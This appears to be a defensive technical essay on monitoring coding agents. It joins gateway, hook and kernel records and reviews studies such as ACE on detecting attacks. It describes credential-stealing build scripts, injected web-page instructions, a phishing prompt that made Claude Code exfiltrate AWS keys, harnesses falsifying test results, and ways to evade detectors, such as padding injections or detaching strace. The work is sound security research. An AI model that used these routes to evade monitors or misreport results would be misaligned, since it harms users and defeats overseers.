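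Malicious and harmless agent sessions often look alike in kernel records. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded system calls and application data for 4,047 agent sessions. Some of the harmless sessions used the same kinds of system call as the attacks. Even on the kernel measurements that best separated the two groups, the median harmless session matched the median malicious one, and differences appeared only in roughly the top tenth of sessions. A threshold on event counts would therefore miss a typical attack, so a detection rule has to specify the attack's effects. In one of the paper's scenarios, a tool package reads a credentials file, copies it to a hidden temporary file and sends it to an attacker, while the user still gets the legitimate work they asked for.

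### Three detection rules

The rules below use the links and the registered harnesses from the join algorithm.

```
R1  unproposed command
    a registered harness starts process p,
    p is not a hook script or a known helper of the harness,
    and no reply at the gateway contains call_of[p]

R2  changed call
    the parsed command differs between the gateway's reply,
    the PreToolUse hook and the first process of the call,
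    and no hook logged a rewrite

R3  secret file, then unapproved host
    in one call's process tree, a process opens a file
    on the list of secrets, and afterwards a process in that tree
    tries to reach a host not approved for this project
```

R1 must exclude hook scripts because the harness starts them without a proposal from the model. It must also wait for tracing records that arrive late. If trace propagation is off, R1 will fire on every command, which at least exposes the faulty configuration.

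R3 counts both refused and successful connections. It has no exception for files or hosts that the user mentioned, although such an exception would remove many false alarms. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the prompt that the employee pasted named both the credentials file and the outside address, so the exception would have suppressed the alert. It is safer to exempt files and hosts from a list that someone approved before the session.

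Applied to the joined record of `make test`, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Evidence for `call_01` | Result |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | the harness (388) started bash (410), and the gateway's reply contains `call_01` | no alert |
| R2 | `make test` appears in the reply, in the hook's input and in bash's arguments | no alert |
| R3 | `cat` (502) opened the credentials file at 10:02:36, and `curl` (503) tried `files.example.net` at 10:02:37 | alert |

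R3 can fire on the sandbox's evidence alone. An analyst then uses the gateway and hook records to decide whether a request to test this repository could explain the read and the connection.

R3 would miss the slower theft, in which the developer unknowingly publishes the copied credentials. It would also miss an upload to an approved host. If the project's tests need a cloud service, the service's host will be on the approved list, and the script could upload the file to the attacker's own account there, as in the Claude Cowork attack.

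### Why full agreement doesn't show that an action is harmless

If all three records match, the harness ran the command that reached the gateway, and nobody altered it after that point. The match doesn't show why the model proposed the command. For example, a web page might contain a hidden instruction to upload a project file to an approved site. The model proposes the upload, the harness dispatches it and the proxy allows the connection. All three records then contain the same authorised call, so none of R1, R2 and R3 triggers.

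A remote tool can also become harmful while the proposal, the hook's record and the connection all look the same as before. Anthropic warns that a hosted tool server can change its behaviour at any time after a company approves it, whereas the company can pin a local tool to one version.

A short calculation shows how little agreement is worth. Suppose that 1 call in 1,000 is harmful, that half of the harmful calls leave some disagreement between the records, and that 99% of harmless calls leave none. Among the calls with matching records, the harmful share is

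0.001 × 0.5 / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0005,

or about 1 in 2,000. Agreement has halved the risk. If every harmful call came from steering, all of them would leave matching records, and the risk would stay at about 1 in 1,000.

To find a steered call, an analyst has to look at what the model read before proposing it. The gateway's history contains both the user's request and the earlier tool results. If the destination of an upload first appeared in a web page, and the user never mentioned it, the page may have supplied the instruction. But agents often use addresses and file names they have just read, so this test would flag a lot of ordinary work. It would also have missed the phishing exercise, where the address came from the user.

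### Which layer can act before the effect

| Layer | Before the effect | Only afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | withhold the reply that contains the call | refuse the session's later requests |
| Hook | deny or rewrite the call at PreToolUse | edit the result at PostToolUse |
| Sandbox | refuse each file access or connection as the program attempts it | raise an alert, if the monitor only records |
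| Joined record | run R1 or part of R2, if the hook consults the gateway's log before dispatch | run the full R2, and explain an R3 alert |

The hook can run part of R2 early by looking up `call_01` in the gateway's log and comparing the two commands. It can't check the process's arguments, because the process doesn't exist yet.

R3 falls between the two columns. It can't fire until a process has opened the secret file, so it can't prevent the read, but it can prevent the connection one second later. The component that enforces R3 has to hold each new connection until it has checked whether any process in the same tree has opened a secret file. It can't wait 30 seconds for the tracing data that identifies the call, but it can decide from the process tree alone.

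Detectors that need a whole session always run too late for this. King and colleagues designed theirs for auditors who examine sessions after they end.

### Combining the verdicts

When layers check an action one after another, any of them can deny it, and this requires no extra software. A call that the gateway removes never reaches the hook, and a command that the hook denies never reaches the sandbox. Claude Code applies the same principle among its hooks by following the strictest decision.

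Suppose the gateway misses 20% of attacks, the hook 10% and the sandbox 5%. These rates are assumptions, though 20% isn't far from the roughly 17% of overeager actions that Anthropic's auto mode misses. If the misses are independent, an attack that gets past the gateway is no more likely than any other to get past the hook. All three layers then miss

0.20 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.001,

or 0.1% of attacks. Without independence, the share could be anything up to 5%. It reaches 5% if every attack that defeats the sandbox also defeats the other two, for example because one fault disables all three. It can't go higher, because the layers can't all miss more often than the best of them does. The same individual rates are therefore compatible with a result 50 times worse than the multiplication suggests.

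False alarms add up in the other direction. If each layer wrongly objects to 1% of harmless calls and the errors are independent, at least one layer objects to

1 − 0.99³ ≈ 2.97%

of them, which is about 300 alarms in 10,000 calls. If all three layers made their mistakes on the same calls, there would be only 100.

A majority rule blocks a call only if at least two of the three layers object. The table compares the two rules under the same assumptions. The worst cases are the highest values possible given each layer's rates.

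| Rule | Missed attacks, independent | Missed attacks, worst case | False alarms in 10,000, independent | False alarms in 10,000, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any layer can deny | 0.1% | 5% | 297 | 300 |
| Majority | 3.3% | 15% | 3 | 150 |

The majority rule nearly eliminates false alarms if the layers' false alarms are independent. It would also let the theft in `make test` through, because only the sandbox would flag it. The sandbox can't flag a command until it is running, so the rule can stop a call before it starts only if the gateway and the hook both flag it.

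A weighted score lets a reliable layer count for more. One way to set the weights is to ask how much more likely each verdict is for an attack than for a harmless call. An objection from the sandbox is 0.95/0.01, or 95 times as likely. Silence from the gateway is only 0.20/0.99, or about 0.2 times as likely, and silence from the hook about 0.1 times. If the errors are independent, the operator can multiply these factors. For `make test`, the result is

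95 × 0.2 × 0.1 ≈ 1.9,

so the alert hardly matters. If 1 call in 1,000 is harmful, the score puts the chance that this one is harmful at about 0.2%.

The score is wrong because it counts the lack of objections from the gateway and the hook as evidence against theft, although neither could have observed it. If the operator leaves out layers that couldn't have observed the effect in question, the factor stays at 95 and the estimate rises to about 9%. Each layer therefore needs a way to report "couldn't observe this" as well as "no objection".

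The last option is to hold the call and ask a person. If 10 of 10,000 calls were attacks and every flagged call went to a reviewer, the reviewer would get about 297 false alarms and 10 real ones, so about 3% would be real. At one minute each, reviewing them all would take about five hours. A reviewer who had grown used to approving flagged calls and let nine in ten attacks through would raise the overall miss rate to about 90%, however well the three layers detected attacks.

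It makes more sense to reserve the reviewer for uncertain cases and have the sandbox block an R3 connection outright. In an unattended run, nobody is available to review a call, so the operator has to decide in advance whether an uncertain call should run. In Claude Code's non-interactive mode, PermissionRequest hooks don't fire, and Anthropic tells operators to use PreToolUse hooks for automated decisions.

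## How much detection improves when layers are combined

The miss rates in the calculations for combined layers were assumptions. Staged attacks such as AgentSight's cover only one or two cases, too few to estimate real rates. In a larger study from September 2026, King and colleagues at the University of Georgia and Amazon Web Services measured the effect of combining layers by comparing detectors that received application records, kernel traces or both for the same agent sessions.

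### The ACE corpus

The researchers' dataset, Agent Cross-Layer Evidence (ACE), contains 4,047 sessions. In each one, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 ran in Claude Code inside a new Docker container. Half of the sessions lasted less than nine seconds. The researchers kept each session's transcript, the list of tools that any connected tool server offered, and a kernel trace. They recorded the trace with strace, a standard Linux program that logs the system calls of a process and its children.

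The attacks follow 17 threat models, most of which pair a route with a goal, such as a poisoned file that makes the agent run a shell command. About half of the sessions use tool servers, and King and colleagues created the attacks in those sessions by altering the source code of real servers. In the other attacks, the harmful instruction arrives through a file, a web page, the agent's memory, a retrieved document or the user's own prompt. The researchers then sorted the attacks into 12 mechanics according to what a sensor could record. For example, a direct read of a credentials file is the same mechanic however the instruction reached the agent.

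An agent may load a tampered tool and never call it, so the researchers counted a session as malicious only if the records showed the attack's effect, such as a read of the credentials file followed by an upload to the attacker's address. There were 1,358 such sessions. The 2,293 negatives include 1,225 ordinary sessions and 1,002 in which the attack was in place but the agent never triggered it. The researchers dropped another 396 sessions in which the agent used the tampered material but the expected effect didn't appear.

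### Three views and ten detectors

The application view uses 29 numbers to describe a session, such as the length of the prompt, the number of tool calls and the share of calls that failed. The kernel view uses 57, including how often each of 14 system calls occurred and how many different files and outside addresses the session touched. The combined view uses all 86. None of the views includes file names or addresses.

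Four of the ten detectors read these numbers. AdaBoost and XGBoost build large sets of decision trees, while TabPFN and TabICL are neural networks pretrained on tables of data. The other six are language models that read a text version of the records. Three Qwen3 models judge each session from instructions and 14 labelled examples. The remaining three are smaller models trained on ACE.

Each detector gives every session a score. King and colleagues compare the detectors by the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the share of attacks caught against the share of harmless sessions flagged as the alarm threshold changes. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

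The researchers tested every detector in two ways. In the easier test, the training sessions included every kind of attack, and the detector was scored on other sessions. In the harder one, they grouped the attack mechanics into seven families, left one family out of the training data, and tested the detector on that family.

### Results on familiar and unseen attacks

On familiar attacks, all ten detectors scored highest when they used both application records and kernel traces. XGBoost, for instance, scored 0.922 on application records, 0.931 on kernel traces and 0.988 on both, so adding application records to the kernel trace cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 6.9% to 1.2%.

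The table gives the results for unseen families.

| Detector | Application | Kernel | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 0.689 | 0.733 | 0.840 |
| XGBoost | 0.703 | 0.750 | 0.850 |
| TabPFN | 0.633 | 0.777 | 0.874 |
| TabICL | 0.636 | 0.764 | 0.801 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.705 | 0.775 | 0.829 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.678 | 0.725 | 0.810 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.672 | 0.741 | 0.723 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on ACE | 0.713 | 0.901 | 0.881 |
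| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on ACE | 0.722 | 0.882 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on ACE | 0.688 | 0.922 | 0.791 |
| Average of the ten | 0.684 | 0.797 | 0.832 |

All ten detectors did better with application records and kernel traces combined than with application records alone, by margins too large to be sampling noise. Compared with kernel traces alone, the combination was reliably better for only four detectors (AdaBoost, XGBoost, TabPFN and Qwen3-80B) and reliably worse for Llama. For the other five, the difference could be chance. Adding kernel traces to application records improved scores by about 0.15 on average, compared with about 0.035 for adding application records to kernel traces.

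King and colleagues suggest that Llama did worse with more evidence because it overfitted to the application text, learning details of the training attacks that didn't carry over to the attack family missing from training.

Llama's kernel score of 0.922 is the highest in the table, but it is probably too high. The text version of the kernel view lists the addresses the session contacted and the temporary files it opened, and some of those names come from the researchers' own attack designs. When the researchers replaced the names with placeholders and retrained Llama, its score fell to 0.759, about the same as XGBoost's score on kernel numbers. A real investigator would have addresses and file names, so removing nearly all of them makes the test too strict. The detector's true performance is presumably somewhere between the two scores.

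The labels could also favour the kernel view, because the same sensors supply the evidence and determine which sessions count as malicious. For 70 of the 141 attack designs, the test for success uses only the kernel trace. King and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 239 malicious sessions whose attack showed up in the application records. For TabPFN, TabICL and the three models trained on ACE, the kernel view still beat the application view on unseen families, and its lead grew for the three trained models. The labels therefore don't seem to explain the kernel view's advantage, at least for those five models.

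The order of events helped detection surprisingly little. Four additional detectors that read the raw stream of system calls scored between 0.517 and 0.578 on unseen families, while a language model that read only a summary of the same stream scored 0.836. This does not necessarily count against a rule such as R3, which depends on a connection following the read of a secret file. The person who writes R3 already knows which two events matter, whereas these detectors had to discover such pairs among the roughly 3,500 events in an average session.

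### Attacks that each view misses

The next table gives the ten detectors' average score on familiar attacks for each mechanic. King and colleagues treat 0.75 as the lowest acceptable score.

| Mechanic | Malicious sessions | Application | Kernel | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell command injection | 264 | 0.812 | 0.846 | 0.915 |
| Direct read of credentials | 227 | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.978 |
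| Silent theft through a log | 244 | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Resource exhaustion | 109 | 0.915 | 0.939 | 0.973 |
| Poisoned audit log | 11 | 0.608 | 0.932 | 0.954 |
| Altered tool schema | 85 | 0.672 | 0.844 | 0.867 |
| Injection in tool metadata | 113 | 0.783 | 0.756 | 0.902 |
| Injection in a retrieved document | 53 | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| File written on injected instructions | 162 | 0.967 | 0.962 | 0.970 |
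| Theft through a redirected connection | 37 | 0.791 | 0.794 | 0.871 |
| Manipulated preferences | 29 | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |
| Persistence in several stages | 24 | 0.883 | 0.867 | 0.982 |

The application view falls below 0.75 on four mechanics. Its worst result, 0.586, is for silent theft through a log, in which a tool reads credentials and copies them to a log while doing its normal job. Neither step appears in the transcript, but the kernel view detects the theft almost perfectly. Of the mechanics in ACE, this one is the most similar to the altered build script in `make test`.

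The kernel view does not detect two attack mechanics well enough. The first, injection in a retrieved document, affects only text and produces no distinctive system calls. The second is manipulated preferences, which neither view detects well enough alone, although the combined view reaches 0.834. Some rows are unreliable because they cover few sessions, especially the one with 11 malicious sessions.

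The corpus also includes three kinds of attack that leave no recognisable trace in either record: false content in a tool's answer, signals hidden in the timing of calls, and data hidden in blank spaces. ACE counts those sessions as negatives, so its scores don't penalise a detector for missing them. In three other threat models, the agent refused every time, so there were no successful attacks to detect.

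### Ready-made rules and scanners

Kernel evidence is useful only with a detector that suits agents. The researchers adapted the default rules of Falco, a widely used open-source monitor for Linux servers, to their traces. At least one rule fired in every session, harmless or not. Claude Code routinely starts shells, opens system account files and writes hidden temporary files, all of which Falco's rules treat as suspicious on a server. Ranking sessions by the number of rules that fired gave an AUROC of 0.572 on unseen families.

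A scanner from Cisco searches a tool server's advertised list of tools for suspicious phrases before the agent runs. On sessions with tool servers, it caught 15.9% of the successful attacks and flagged 16.3% of the other sessions, so a flag gave almost no information about whether an attack had succeeded. For 52 of the 82 tampered designs, no scanner of this kind could have detected the tampering, because the attacker had changed what the server did and left the list as it was.

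### A second agent

To check whether the results depend on Claude Code, King and colleagues recorded 592 more sessions with a different agent, which ran Mistral's Devstral 2 model in a small harness the researchers wrote. They trained or prompted one detector of each type with ACE sessions only, then tested it on attacks from the same families under the new agent.

| Detector and view | Average AUROC | On credential theft |
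|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, combined | 0.842 | 0.718 |
| TabPFN, combined | 0.662 | 0.418 |
| Qwen3-80B, combined | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, kernel | 0.849 | 0.605 |

XGBoost's result on command injection is the most striking evidence in the study for combining layers. The model scored 0.464 on application records alone and 0.618 on kernel traces alone, but 0.941 on the two combined.

TabPFN's low average comes mainly from one number, the count of paths in the temporary folder. Claude Code always writes there, but the second harness didn't in 57% of the new sessions, and TabPFN handled the resulting zero counts incorrectly. A harness update could cause a similar failure without any attack.

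Of the five families, all four detectors did worst on credential theft, the one most relevant to `make test`. Qwen's near-perfect score may be due more to the sessions than to Qwen's ability. The second collection has only 13 attacks and 7 harmless tasks, each repeated about 30 times, and attacks can be easy to tell apart from harmless tasks in such a small set.

### Assigning events to sessions

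A detector needs to know which session each kernel event belongs to. ACE ensures this with the isolation approach to correlation, applied to whole sessions. Each session has its own container and its own copy of strace, which writes to its own log.

A test of session separation ran three sessions at once, ten times over. The 30 sessions were scripts, with no agent involved, and each script put its own tag into its commands, file names and output. Strace recorded 8,240 events. Of these, 720 carried a tag, and none appeared in another session's log. A separate monitor on the host checked the process numbers against the containers and also found no errors.

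The result is convincing for sessions in separate containers, where the design makes mix-ups unlikely. It doesn't show that anyone can assign an event to the right tool call within a session, which King and colleagues call a harder open problem. It also doesn't cover agents that run inside a code editor, or without a container on a machine shared with other programs, and many developers run agents in these ways.

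The test also assumes an honest agent. Strace runs inside the container, which has permission to trace processes, so a malicious agent could try to detach strace. The attempt would probably appear in the log, but none of the detectors looks for it.

### Differences from a live gateway and hook

ACE measures only two layers. It builds its application view from the harness's transcript and the list of tools, without a gateway or a hook. A transcript contains much of the text that a gateway would log, but there is no second copy to compare it with, so it can't show whether a router altered a reply on the way.

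The application view also lacked the user's initial prompt, which a gateway normally has, in 1,176 of the 4,047 sessions (29%). This could have put the application view at a disadvantage, so King and colleagues rescored the six language models on sessions with a recorded prompt. The kernel and combined views still beat the application view for all six.

More importantly, the combined view doesn't join the layers' records. XGBoost receives the number of tool calls and the number of files opened in a session, but nothing that links a particular call to a particular file. The study therefore can't show how much the join algorithm would help, though I expect a joined record to be more useful to a detector than two lists of totals.

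The detectors also score only finished sessions. In ACE, the thefts always appear to succeed at the network level because the test network accepted every outgoing connection. The same attack would leave a different pattern of system calls behind an egress proxy that refuses unknown hosts.

### Precision when attacks are rare

More than a third of the sessions that ACE scores are malicious. An operator's real traffic presumably contains far fewer attacks, so a larger share of alerts would be false even if the detector's detection and false-positive rates stayed the same.

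Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven earlier evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. None of the eleven varied the share. To correct for this, they calculate precision, the fraction of alerts that are real attacks:

precision = *πR* / (*πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*).

Here *π* is the share of sessions that contain an attack, *R* is the share of attacks the detector catches, and *F* is the share of harmless sessions it flags.

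On ACE's sessions with tool servers, XGBoost with the combined view caught 92.2% of the attacks and flagged 3.8% of the sessions without attacks. The table applies these two rates to 10,000 sessions. The first row uses the same share of attacks as the test.

| Share of attacks | Attacks caught | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 3,596 | 232 | 94% |
| 2% | 184 | 372 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 380 | 2.4% |

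All three rows use the same detector, but in the last one an analyst would investigate about 40 false alerts for each real attack. A stricter threshold helps somewhat. When XGBoost is set to flag only 0.88% of harmless sessions, it still catches 86.2% of attacks, and precision at the lowest attack rate rises to about 9%.

When 1 session in 1,000 is an attack, a detector that catches 92.2% of attacks can flag at most about 0.09% of harmless sessions for at least half of its alerts to be real. This test had 1,140 harmless sessions, so the limit would be about one false alert, and the corpus is too small to tell whether a detector has achieved that rate. These figures are for familiar attacks, and precision on unseen ones would probably be lower.

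Precision also depends on what the harmless sessions look like. Abbasi and colleagues tested a simple detector that scores sessions by the tools an agent calls and by general features such as the number of calls. Its AUROC was 0.879, higher than XGBoost's on unseen attacks in ACE. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 11.7% when the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when they resembled attacks. Coding agents routinely read configuration files and contact outside services, so many of their harmless sessions may resemble attacks.

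Strong results from a single layer also look weaker when anomalies are rare. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that reads only the tool calls logged at a tool gateway. It learns the usual order of calls and the conditions for each one from harmless traces, then flags departures. For an agent that directs patients to hospital departments, the best version caught 96.3% of anomalies with a precision of 96.7%. But half of the test traces were anomalies, so these figures imply it flagged about 3.3% of the harmless ones. If 2% of traces were anomalies, precision would fall to about 37%.

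TraceAegis shows that one layer can detect many attacks when an agent follows a fixed routine. In an exercise at a technology company, it flagged 132 of 140 traces in which attackers had disturbed the agent's usual sequence of steps. A coding agent's work is much less regular, and such a detector would also learn to treat running the tests after editing the code as normal.

### Unfamiliar tools and new data

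A detector may also be used with tools that weren't in its training data. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by hiding the names of more and more tools from three detectors. With all names visible, a small neural network that reads the sequence of calls scored highest, at 0.936. A detector based on tools and general features scored 0.879, and one that ignored tool names scored 0.830. With all names hidden, the order was reversed, and the neural network scored lowest, at 0.674. The ranking changed when about half of the tool calls involved unfamiliar tools.

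False alerts increased even more sharply. At a threshold set on the training data, the neural network flagged 4.5% of harmless sessions when all the tools were in its training data and 73.7% when none were. Hiding some tool names at random during training largely prevented this, because it trained the network to work without them. ACE's numbers don't include tool names and so avoid this problem, but TabPFN failed with temporary files for a similar reason: the detector received a value that wasn't in its training data.

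The results were worse when the type of data, the tools and the attacks all changed at once. Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic agent sessions, and tested them on AgentDojo, a set of recorded runs. The detectors scored between 0.473 and 0.520, which is no better than guessing. The same types of detector scored between 0.741 and 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo itself.

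This is partly because detectors can learn how a dataset was made. In AgentDojo, five fixed attack phrases occurred in 99.6% of the hijacked sessions and in none of the harmless ones, so a detector could do very well by recognising those phrases. King and colleagues' second agent is a milder test, because the same researchers designed both sets of attacks and recorded them the same way. A company that installed an ACE detector for its own agents would be somewhere between these two situations and would have to measure false alerts on its own traffic before trusting any threshold.

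One detector, AlignmentCheck, did transfer. It is a prompt released by Meta that has a language model judge whether each action serves the user's request, and it needs no training on either dataset. With an open Llama model it scored 0.930 on AgentDojo but flagged 17.3% of harmless sessions, so its precision would be 9.6% if 2% of sessions were attacks. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 the precision was 32% on AgentDojo but only 5.4% on AgentDrift.

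Only one of these tests, a simple experiment, involved an attacker who tried to avoid detection. Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the injected text in each attacked session. The share of attacks the neural network caught fell from 68.2% to zero, because the network had learned that tool results in attacked sessions tend to be short. The researchers didn't check whether the longer injections would still deceive an agent. ACE's application view also includes the length of tool results. An attacker whose code runs on the machine can also change many of the kernel counts by opening extra files or starting extra processes.

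## How several layers fail at once

A common-cause failure is one fault or attack that defeats several layers at once. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the safety systems of the Large Hadron Collider's underground experiments, separates this risk from the risk that two barriers happen to fail together. Let *c* be the chance that a common cause defeats both barriers, and let *a* and *b* be the chances that each fails when there is no common cause. Then

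chance that both fail = *c* + (1 − *c*)*ab*.

If each barrier fails on its own 1% of the time (*a* and *b*) and a common cause disables both 0.1% of the time (*c*), both fail about 0.11% of the time, or 11 times as often as they would without the common cause. Making one barrier ten times as reliable only reduces this to about 0.10%, so in this case an operator gains more by finding out what the barriers share than by improving either one.

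The layers around an agent can share a trust assumption, an administrator account or configuration, a detection model, or a machine that the agent can alter.

### Layers that trust the same person

Anthropic encountered a shared trust assumption in a phishing exercise in February 2026. A researcher sent an employee an ordinary-looking email, along the lines of "can you run this for me?", with a prompt ready to paste into Claude Code. The prompt read like routine task instructions, but its setup steps included reading `~/.aws/credentials`, encoding the contents and sending them to an outside address. The employee launched Claude Code with the prompt. In 25 retries, Claude completed the theft 24 times.

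Anthropic's defences in the model check for departures from what the user wants. Here the user had supplied the instruction, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. A permission prompt would have gone to the employee who had just pasted the text. These seemingly separate checks all depend on the user's judgement, and the employee had already trusted the email. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

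Claude's own caution gave almost no protection against this phishing prompt in the 25 runs. Because every run used the same prompt, the runs don't measure how often such phishing would work in general.

Anthropic concludes that only limits in the environment work in such a case. A file boundary can stop the agent from reading the credentials, and an egress control can block the upload whatever the user intended. A hook that always blocks that path might also have caught this prompt, but it would miss a script that builds the path at runtime.

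The limits must not depend on the user's approval. Under Claude Code's default sandbox rules, the file is readable and the deceived employee could have approved the connection. An egress limit also fails if the attacker sends the data to an allowed host, as in the Cowork theft.

Strict limits hinder legitimate work. Some tasks need cloud credentials, so the operator has to supply credentials with narrower permissions or leave those steps to a person. A fixed list of allowed hosts delays any project that needs a host not on it.

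Layers can also fail together when they all rely on the harness for accurate data. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a harness that gives false information to the model and also falsifies its own record. In 14 runs, their software replaced a failing test's output with a passing one before it reached either. A log of the model traffic, kept outside the harness, therefore also contained the false result, which misled a model that examined the log.

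A second log recorded the exit code of the test process, the number a program returns to report success or failure. It showed that the reported result was false in all 11 runs that had a failing result to change, and it raised no false alarms in 14 control runs. For `make test`, the gateway and hook records both contain "24 tests passed", but they don't independently confirm the result because both got it from the harness.

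### One administrator or one settings file

If a company distributes the gateway's address, the hook settings and the sandbox rules in one central file, a mistaken update could remove all three layers from every laptop at once. An attacker who stole the administrator's account could do the same. Central settings protect the layers from the agent but make an administrator's mistakes more damaging.

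Companies handle a similar problem with payments by having one person approve a payment and another make it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies the same idea to records, using an invented case about an agent that emails documents. The agent writes its own log, the identity team exports the log of approvals, and the IT department exports the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

A company could likewise have one team manage the model gateway and another manage the egress proxy, with neither able to change the other's rules. This slows work, because a new tool may need changes from both teams and incident responders need access to both systems. A small company without two teams can at least send each update to a few machines first.

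Separate teams don't help if the company wants to change the logs. Dai and colleagues therefore compared their log of model traffic with the model provider's copies, which the company can't change. All 708 calls in one set of runs matched exactly. This check covers only model traffic, and it requires the provider to keep the prompts, which a company with confidential data may not want.

A component that can grant exceptions is another shared weakness. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. Anthropic notes that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's approval can get that process to run a command outside the sandbox. In the first version of Claude Cowork, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, and no component could grant such an exception. Anthropic later dropped this design to improve reliability.

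### Judges that miss the same attacks

Two detectors can make the same mistakes even if different people built them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by five coding agents and also found substantial overlap in the failures.

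*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often checks on agent actions fail together. The test set had 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. The checks were a set of 174 text patterns and four language models acting as judges. The table gives results for three of these checks, counting an action as caught if the check blocked it or referred it to a person.

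| Pair | Each misses alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Patterns and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts such results into a number of independent layers. If *P* is the measured joint miss rate and *g* is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates, the number is

*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*.

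For the two judges, this is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3. For the patterns and one judge, it is about 2. Using judges from different vendors made little difference, at least where Yang had a record of which model answered.

A check's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to the other checks. Yang added rules for cloud services to the patterns, which cut their miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% when referrals counted as misses. But the new rules caught no attack that any group of three judges had missed. A crude blocklist missed 85.7% of attacks on its own, yet it caught a few that such groups had missed.

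The results are less favourable to text patterns than they appear in the table. Developers had tuned the patterns on one of the three collections of actions and patched them after testing on another. On the third, which covers cloud services and similar systems, the patterns missed 52.9% of the attacks. On a further collection from another team, the patterns and the judges shared many more of their misses. No attacker adapted to the checks in any of these tests, and Yang doesn't claim to have shown that the checks fail independently. Yang also couldn't determine how much of the overlap in the judges' misses came from similar models and how much from attacks that are hard for any model.

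Combining patterns with a judge takes little computing time, but someone has to maintain the patterns and deal with their false alarms. It also wouldn't help with `make test`, because both checks read only the text of the proposed action. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* recommends protections that measure different things and use different technologies. For an agent, that means also checking the processes and connections themselves, which requires running a kernel monitor and a proxy.

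An operator can also lose model diversity without noticing. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one judge, but an older version answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of these, the only sign was a field that named the model. If the gateway and the hook use different models, the operator should record which model produced each verdict, in case a provider's fallback sends both checks to the same model.

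### A machine the agent can alter

On a developer's laptop, the hook, the sandbox and the kernel monitor all depend on one operating system. A program that gained full control of it could disable all three and delete their local logs. Some logs can be altered without that control. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents write their logs to a simple JSON file that a malicious skill or tool can overwrite. The paper recommends allowing only the runtime to write to the log and keeping the log in append-only or tamper-evident storage. This would stop an ordinary tool from overwriting the log, but not a program that controls the kernel.

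Moving a layer to another machine removes the shared weakness. NVIDIA does this with dedicated hardware. A cheaper measure is to send each record to a server as soon as it is created. An attacker who later takes over the laptop can then stop new records but can't erase those already sent.

Separating the layers has drawbacks besides the extra equipment. A remote proxy may not receive the name of the program that opened a connection, and a virtual machine strong enough to contain an agent can also shut out endpoint software. Traffic can also bypass a remote layer unless the network forces it through. Dai and colleagues confined 84 of their runs to a network whose only exit was their logging proxy, and no direct outside connection succeeded.

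### When the joined record is wrong or missing

Joining the records creates another shared component. If all three logs pass through one collector, a full disk there can stop them all. A stalled collector is also easy to mistake for a period of low activity. Each source can send a running count of its events every minute, so the operator can compare the number sent with the number received. The sandbox should be able to block a connection without waiting for the collector.

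**Dropped events.** A harness can lose records without any attack. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, had left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 unmodified runs. For example, when the model sent several calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection, leaving a record that looked complete.

A missing record shouldn't count as a violation. In one of Zhao's examples, a policy requires a person's approval for each email, but the company has lost the approval log for the hour in question. Zhao labels that email "undecidable" and reports the lost log as a separate problem. The rules for joined records need the same option. If the gateway's log is missing, rule R1, which looks for commands the model never proposed, should report that it couldn't check the command.

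A hash chain, such as the one that protects Aegis's log, can reveal that an entry was changed later, but not that it was false when the harness wrote it. Dai and colleagues made a harness omit a reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14, and the hash chain verified in all 28. Zhao likewise distinguishes integrity, which means that nobody has changed the entries, from completeness, which means that none are missing.

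Careful reading doesn't solve the problem either. Dai and colleagues made one alteration in each of 115 records and mixed the altered records with the originals. One model detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Another detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, detected 37% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 10% of the originals.

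Comparing the harness's record with a log kept outside the harness worked much better. With rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. Its check for invented or changed text flagged none of 84 unaltered records. The researchers then gave a model the rules and asked it to invent entries that would pass. The model succeeded 35 times by repeating a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. Allowing each outside entry to support only one entry in the harness's record stopped this attack, but the stricter check also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from another harness.

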